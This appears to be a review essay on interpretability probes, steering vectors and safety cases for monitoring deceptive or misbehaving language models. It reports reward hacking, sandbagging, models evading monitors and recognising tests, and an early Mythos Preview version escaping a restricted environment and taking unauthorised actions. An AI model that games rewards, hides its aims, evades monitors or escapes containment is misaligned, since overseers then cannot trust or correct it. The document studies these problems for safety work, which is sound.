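*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in a product with real users. A second language model can do this by reading every prompt, but that takes considerable computation. A probe adds almost none, because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

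The researchers trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by combining requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
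| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging accounts for the first row. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 100)/200 = 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the attack barely affects it. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

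Using the highest score in the prompt prevents this dilution but causes more false alarms, because each additional harmless token is another chance for one. One probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens flagged 44 percent of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the redesigned probe computes a weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Training on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

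The new design still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, even though the training data included such conversations. It also missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same disguised attacks, missed 21 percent. No method was best on every test. The researchers got the lowest overall error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on this work.

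This pragmatic approach worked without an explanation of how Gemini represents a cyberattack, because experts could label the prompts and the researchers could see each failure in their results. With hidden deception, experts can't label the examples this way, and researchers can't see each failure.

### Monitors for reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by a shortcut, such as copying the answers to a test, instead of doing the task its developers intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts.

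Goodfire computed a direction as a difference of averages over simple, artificial coding examples and found that it was also active during real hacks. The company says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when reading the chain of thought. If so, they are a good example of a tool that carries over from easy data to hard data.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, when at least half of all attempts contain a hack, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right at least half the time, so the rate of false alarms on honest attempts matters more than the number of hacks caught. Second, the internet texts that Goodfire lists as activating the direction most, including one about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, suggest that it represents the idea of gaming a measure. It could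 therefore also activate when a model identifies a loophole but doesn't use it. Independent researchers could check this by testing the probes on attempts in which the model discusses cheating but works honestly.

### Readable properties that do not drive behaviour

A probe that carries over to new data may still be useless for changing what the model does. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied how the ability to read information from a model and the ability to change its behavior develop during training. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four groups of simple tasks, using eight published copies of each model saved from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000.

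Probes could read the relevant property almost perfectly from the first copy onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models took much longer to use it. The AUROC of the largest model's own answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much this increased the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, compared with adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within the range of the random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction made the right answer less likely, and in the remaining one it made the right answer more likely.

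The five exceptions may mean little, since chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside that range. The general lack of effect is better supported, but it has several possible explanations. The best direction for detecting a property often differs from the best one for changing it, and Xun tested only the former. The pushes also had fixed lengths, while the size of the activations changed during training. In the largest model, a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction at step 1,000, but only half the typical size at the end. Finally, a property that probes can detect perfectly in a barely trained model may be present mainly in the wording of the prompt, as in the tests on random networks. A repeat of the experiment on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

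Tiwari and colleagues found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a truth probe and the model it reads rely on largely different features. The probe's direction still affects the model's behaviour, mostly through a few features that matter to both. When Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had been told to answer deceptively about true and false statements, removing the entire direction changed 18.1 percent of its answers, and removing just 16 shared features had two-thirds of that effect.

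Removing the 16 shared features made the model more likely to answer "False", but it did not amount to control over honesty. In a test on 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent. Someone who counted the changed answers without checking their direction could have mistaken this for influence over lying.

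Ying and colleagues found another reason to distinguish between reading a model's internal states and changing them. Steering along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident. The general direction was therefore the worse choice for changing the model, even though it detects falsehoods across the widest range of data.

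### Steering that works only on average

Steering vectors that change a model's behaviour may not do so reliably. In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that a steering vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, with no effect on some and the opposite of the intended effect on others. They could not steer some behaviours at all, and vectors often worked less well when the prompt changed.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to find out why steering vectors are unreliable. They made vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors from every type worked on average, but their effects were very uneven, and they often pushed individual answers the wrong way. For the same behaviour, different types of prompt often gave vectors that pointed in different directions, and none was clearly better than the rest. As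 with deception probes, more than one direction can work.

This variation matters for audits like that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting a vector might, on average, weaken a model's awareness of being tested but strengthen it for some inputs. If so, good behaviour in any one steered run is weak evidence of how the model would act without that awareness.

Braun and colleagues did find that steering was less reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in different directions, which can serve as a warning sign. Each pair of training prompts gives one difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs for one behaviour give (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), while two pairs for another give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both behaviours get the vector (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with that vector in the first case and only 0.45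 in the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's thesis on the same question, found the same pattern across 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. This fits the thesis's explanation that steering depends on how far the linear representation hypothesis holds.

Braun also found that a behaviour was easier to steer when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in steering success.

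The two studies may be measuring different things. The size of the difference between two averages doesn't account for how much the examples in each group vary. Averages 4 units apart are poorly separated if the examples typically vary by 4 units, but averages 2 units apart are well separated if the examples vary by half a unit. The studies also judged success differently. Braun used questions with two possible answers, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* scored how strongly a trait appeared in the model's responses. Until somebody compares both measures on the same behaviours, developers should treat them as reasons to test a vector more thoroughly, not as substitutes for testing.

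### Could an explanation have predicted the failures?

Researchers first found almost all of these failures through wider testing, but they could have predicted at least one from the probe's formula. A few lines of algebra show that an averaging probe would miss a short attack in a long prompt. Working this out requires understanding the probe but not Gemini.

Explanations based on the model's representations have a more mixed record. Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer to new data by measuring its similarity to a second probe trained on that data. The measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC. But it amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so it is unsurprising that a probe does well when it agrees with one trained on that data. Developers with enough labelled data to compute the measure could test the first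 probe directly.

Von Klinski and colleagues started from failures that testing had revealed and looked for a cause. They suspected that the probes had learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, because honest replies in the training data usually do. To check, they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the replies "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule about brackets, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Nearly every earlier probe preferred the false reply. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that obedience no longer went with truth. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

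| Probe | True and false replies after the same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe's perfect score on the second test is unsurprising because its training data had the same structure. Its success with characters is more impressive because it was never trained on them. A diagnosis led to a repair that worked on different data, as people who want explanations would hope.

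But the diagnosis did not reliably predict which probes would fail. The DolusChat probe, which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained on a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies, did worst of the four on the obedience test but still did well with characters. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but 0.17 with characters. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounding properties yet to be found.

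Yoo and Skapars (2026) come closest to predicting whether a probe's results will carry over to new data, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 on one in which the model is asked to confirm a lie about insider trading, 0.706 on false reports about such trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect the deception.

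Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most. A language model that had not seen the new datasets described each direction from the examples at its two extremes and judged whether it looked like deception in general or a quirk of the role-play data. Restricting the probe to the 19 most promising directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the false reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. A search for the best directions using labelled examples from the new datasets reached 0.929 on the false reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

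The study's rough interpretation gave useful guidance about unfamiliar data before anyone had labels for it, even though nobody had confirmed the interpretation by intervening on the model. The guidance was weakest for the dataset least like the training data, where developers would have needed it most. The study also covers only one small model and one source of training data.

Pragmatists can fairly claim that testing rather than theory exposed the limits of these tools, and supporters of validation can add that the useful tests were those that separated properties that usually occur together. Explanations helped developers repair probes more than they helped them predict failures. But all these tests needed labelled examples, and nobody has those for a lie that arises on its own in a more capable model. A model trained against a monitor can also learn to evade it, and good results from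 before that training then no longer apply. In such cases, developers have to judge which old results are relevant. Partial interpretations like Yoo and Skapars's are so far the only evidence here that understanding a probe's directions can improve that judgement without new labels.

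## What safety claims these tools can support

Even if a monitor's test results hold for the text and model it is used on, developers still have to decide how strong a safety claim those results justify. Most of the limits on that claim come from three short calculations: how many tests without a failure it takes to show a low failure rate, how often an alarm is correct when the danger is rare, and how much a second monitor adds.

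### How many tests a low failure rate needs

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* successes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

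Developers can easily run three million prompts through a language model, but judging the answers is harder. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, so developers would have to use another model as the judge. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind.

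The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts are ten rewordings each of 300 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials. The trials also have to come from the same mix of cases as real use. If the tests resemble only 99 percent of the cases the model will meet, the overall failure rate could still be 1 percent after three million clean trials, because the model might fail every time in the untested 1 percent.

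At that point, more tests of the same kind hardly help, and developers need a reason to think that the untested cases are like the tested ones. An explanation of how the tool works can provide that reason or show that the cases differ. For example, someone who knows that a probe averages its scores over all tokens can tell that results on short prompts are no guide to results on long ones. The worst case is a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because then none of the tests resembles real use.

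### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers had the same argument about ordinary software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. That is an average of one failure every 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't save enough time. In one experimental program, the trend in failure rates implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

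Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In one command and control system they describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the common faults appeared early and the rare ones remained. Developers who look for a language model's failures and train them away should expect the same pattern. They also need a long run of tests without failures after each repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

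Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what somebody with no other knowledge should conclude from *t₀* hours without a failure. The chance that the system will survive another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run another million is about 0.1 percent. Greater confidence requires grounds other than this record. Engineers who build physical structures often have such grounds, because a bridge that holds twice its expected load will also hold the expected load. Software failures come from particular combinations of events, and there is usually no load to increase.

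Sometimes an explanation of why a tool works identifies a quantity that makes the tool more likely to fail as it increases. For a probe that averages its scores across a prompt, that quantity is the prompt's length, so developers can test the probe on the longest prompts a product allows. Nobody knows what the equivalent quantity would be for a deception probe.

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But the evidence came from many copies in use, and Littlewood and Strigini were asking whether anybody could justify such confidence before the software was in use.

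Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that cheap computing had made much more testing possible. The main doubts had moved to questions such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They would now put more emphasis on the difference between a claim and people's confidence in it. Good design practice and proofs are evidence that a kind of failure is absent, and they call the probability of this the "probability of perfection". Tests put an upper limit on how often the failure is likely to happen.

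Explanations and test results can strengthen each other. Suppose developers are 99 percent sure that an explanation rules out some failure, and that if they are wrong, the model fails once in 1,000 uses. They then run 3,000 trials without a failure. Such a faulty model would pass all 3,000 only 5 percent of the time, so the probability that the developers are wrong falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. The chance of a failure on the next use is then about one in two million. Without the explanation, the same trials would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 1,000.

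That result depends on 99 percent confidence in the explanation being justified, and on the failure being as common in tests as in use. Researchers had to revise their explanation twice even for the tiny card-shuffling networks. If only 50 percent confidence were justified, the same 3,000 trials would leave a chance of failure of about one in 21,000.

### Alarms when the danger is rare

Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of bad cases and raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases, it would produce these results:

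| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, less than 1 percent, are correct. The error rates used here are also optimistic, because the best-known deception probe caught 73 percent of deceptive cases after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold.

The probe is still useful for choosing what to review. Reviewers can read about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 bad ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends this arrangement in a companion essay to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Investigators can then examine the flagged transcripts with slower methods. If this second check had the same error rates as the probe, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 bad and 100 harmless transcripts would remain. A developer who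 punished users or shut down an agent based on the probe's score alone would almost always be acting on a false alarm.

Only about one in 200,000 of the cases that the probe passes is bad, but that figure is an average over many unrelated cases. It can't be applied to a single model that deceives people in one consistent way. A model that told ten lies would almost certainly trigger the probe at least once if the probe missed 5 percent of lies at random. But if the missed lies are all of one kind, a model that tells only that kind can tell 10,000 without triggering it.

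### Whether two monitors fail together

Developers can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. The share of bad cases that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of cases will together miss 1 percent if their misses are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same cases.

Two monitors can miss the same lies even if different people built them and neither affects the other. Suppose one lie in ten is subtle, and each monitor misses 91 percent of the subtle lies and 1 percent of the rest. Each then misses 10 percent of all lies, and 8.3 percent get past both, because a lie that one misses is probably subtle, so the other will probably miss it too. Littlewood and Strigini give this reason for expecting separately written programs to fail on the same inputs.

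Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed, on average, on 0.07 percent of them. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider it clear that separate versions give some gain over a single one, but report disagreement about how much.

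The disagreement matters because the estimated chance of failure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that vote on every output, each wrong once in a million runs. At one run per second, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testers cannot easily check the assumption either. In another of their examples, joint failures are hundreds of times more common than independence implies, but a century of testing would most likely reveal none.

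DeepMind's team values interpretability partly because its tools should have different weaknesses from other safety methods. This is plausible for a probe and a model that reads the chain of thought, since they use different information. But they could still share a failure, for instance if the probe's makers took their training labels from the chain of thought. Testing both monitors on known lies and counting the ones both miss would reveal this problem only if the test included the kind of lie that fools both. People who understood what each monitor relies on could notice the shared dependence even without an example of such a lie.

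### Proof of misbehaviour and proof of its absence

Developers can show that a model misbehaved with one well-documented case, but they can't prove that it never will, however many clean transcripts they collect. The DeepMind team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". In its example, a model introduces a security hole into important monitoring code, and the developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. Scheming would call for an alarm, and confusion for an ordinary fix. Because the investigators are explaining a specific event, they can look for evidence that distinguishes between a few competing explanations. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so it suits this kind of investigation but is a poor way to prove that a model is aligned.

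Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for more when he wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. At present, people discover each jailbreak by trial and error.

Some people hope interpretability will catch deceptive AI because a model can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, while its internal processes seem much harder to fake. Nanda once accepted a version of this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda says people who make the argument are strict about the flaws of behavioural tests but lenient about equally deep flaws in interpretability, whose tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda doubts that either approach will be highly reliable against systems far smarter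 than people, and tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. This forecast assumes that humans do the research, and Nanda doesn't claim to know what large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve.

One of Nanda's reasons is that a search may have missed the deception, and nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model would be enough. As an idealised example, suppose auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that they would recognise it on sight. If they search 30 percent of the model and find nothing, the chance is still about 7 percent. If they search 90 percent and find nothing, it is about 1 percent. But if they would recognise the mechanism only half the time, searching 90 percent leaves a chance of about 6 percent.

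Real searches provide weaker evidence than this. If training has discouraged whatever the auditors' tools can detect, a surviving mechanism is more likely to be in the part of the model they can't read, so they learn very little from finding nothing elsewhere.

A commenter on Nanda's essay suggests avoiding the problem this way: if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replies that, as far as they know, no explanation accounts for more than roughly 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it describes. According to a further reply, sparse autoencoder reconstructions could carry unexplained information in the exact values of their coefficients, so a model rebuilt from the parts researchers think they understand might still contain the deception.

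Incrimination is also difficult, because internal evidence may not persuade other people that a model is deceptive. A commenter who works on AI control (getting useful work out of models safely even if they are misaligned) doubts that it will. The dispute over whether Claude believes it is being tested or only registers that a prompt looks artificial gives this doubt some support. Internal evidence is more persuasive when it leads investigators to something others can check, such as the half-translated training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian.

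### What developers' risk reports rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports of 2026 have roughly this form. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 made four main claims:

1. Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals.
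3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from the assessment.
4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult.

Interpretability contributed to the second claim, along with simulated scenarios and monitoring of real use. The Anthropic report also lists "exploratory" interpretability investigations among the evidence for the third claim.

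METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, saw the unredacted report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. It also accepts the second claim, which concerns only what the assessment found. Its verdict on the third claim is "Uncertain". METR's reviewers thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and they knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. They also objected that Anthropic never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

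METR adds that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This large track record puts a low upper limit on how often the model causes visible harm in ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence that the model isn't waiting for a rare opportunity to cause harm.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that a model might decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. Good behaviour would then be insufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, mainly because they seem to lack the skill to hide so well without earlier slips. It is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models. In this argument, interpretability tools supplement evidence about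 what the models can do.

The same report infers from the good record of earlier models that Anthropic's methods tend to produce models without dangerous goals, but gives this less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for such arguments. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is

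(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten good models in a row would give 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even this is probably optimistic, since it depends on the next model being of the same kind as those ten.

Anthropic estimates the overall risk from the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt gets past monitoring and security. If the first were 1 percent and the second 10 percent, and they were independent, the risk would be 0.1 percent. But a model that could hide its aims from auditors would probably also be better than average at evading monitors, which would bring the risk closer to 1 percent. Both estimates also rely on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If the model deliberately did badly on those tests, both estimates would be too low.

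Internal evidence has been more prominent where developers already had misbehaviour to investigate. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless and unauthorised actions to complete their tasks. In one case, a version escaped from a restricted environment and published details of how it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. Hugobowne's summary of the system card, in *Section 4a*, adds that such features were active during the forbidden actions even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking its occasional reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

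These findings are about particular actions, and the tools can best support claims of that kind. The findings don't support Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview has no coherent harmful goals, but they don't conflict with it either, since a model can represent a rule as broken without having any plan beyond its current task.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recently disclosed misbehaviour by models in cybersecurity evaluations, though it said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". An instance of Mythos 5 with access to Anthropic's internal documents and code also reviewed the company's risk report. It can read far more than a person, but it may share blind spots with the models under review.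 The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but did not.

Outside scrutiny is growing in other ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Can regulators get the assurance they ask for?

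Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines increasingly presume evidence that no behavioural test can provide. They examined 21 policy instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, which in their view call for reviewable evidence that models have no hidden objectives and will not escape control. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same test record as a model without one. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce such evidence and the access outside verifiers have.

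The logic is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. If concealment is imperfect, behavioural tests still provide some evidence, because a deceptive model has to avoid revealing its objective in every test. Anthropic argues this way about Opus 4.6, but METR objected that Anthropic had not shown that the model's ability to hide was limited enough.

It is less certain that regulators require so much. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy the letter of a law by describing its own procedures. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the official text and used secondary sources for the others. In their account, SB-53 kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but replaced independent safety checks with disclosure, so it requires statements from developers more than proof.

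Their remedy is to add internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside organisations already run before a model's release. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", a developer would supply three things:

- a probe that predicts which prompts call for a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- an experiment identifying components that the model needs in order to refuse
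- a comparison with the model before safety training, to show that the mechanism arose during that training

An outside verifier would reproduce all three on secure hardware and publish the result, even a failure. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

The requirement for three kinds of evidence is sensible, since a probe that detects only the topic of a prompt could pass the first test and fail the second. But the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can check on held-out examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to help with weapons. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The proposal would therefore improve the evidence for claims that behavioural tests can already partly support, but not for the claims that motivated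 it. The 0.95 threshold also draws on the deception probe's original results, and that probe did much worse on other kinds of lies.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the risk of replacing one weak form of assurance with another that looks more scientific. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Littlewood and Strigini gave similar advice about software. When nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, it is better for society not to deploy the system, or to openly accept a higher risk as a political decision, than to overstate the technical evidence.

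Developers can also base a safety case on control. They assume that the model may be misaligned and argue that the safeguards around it would prevent serious harm anyway, so they don't need to prove that it has no hidden aims. People can test the safeguards by having a model or a red team attack them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that some laws concern the model itself. Still, when a developer is deciding whether to deploy a model, a claim about safeguards that people have tried to break is usually easier to support than a claim about everything inside the model.

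The table ranks the main uses of probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders from the least demanding to the most.

| Use | Evidence it needs | What an explanation adds | Is it justified now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | A separate check of each lead | Little | Yes |
| Choosing transcripts for review | Catch and false-alarm rates on realistic cases, and capacity to review the alarms | Warning of inputs on which the tool will fail | Yes, for kinds of misconduct with labelled examples |
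| Showing that an internal change alters behaviour | Runs with and without the change, matched random changes, and checks for side effects | Grounds for saying what the change did to the model | Yes, for the scenarios tested |
| Finding out why a model did something harmful | Tests that separate the rival explanations, using tools with different weaknesses | An account of that one action, which is the aim | Sometimes |
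| Putting a limit on the rate of a known failure | About 3/p clean, independent trials for a limit of p, and a judge that recognises the failure | Reasons to think the tests resemble use | Yes for moderate rates, rarely for very low ones |
| Relying on several monitors to stop rare, severe actions | Joint misses on known bad cases, including attempts at evasion | Discovery of shared causes of failure | Only as one layer among other safeguards |
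| Certifying that a model has no hidden aim | Nearly complete coverage, and proof that the search would recognise such an aim | The main evidence, since clean tests can't settle the matter | No |
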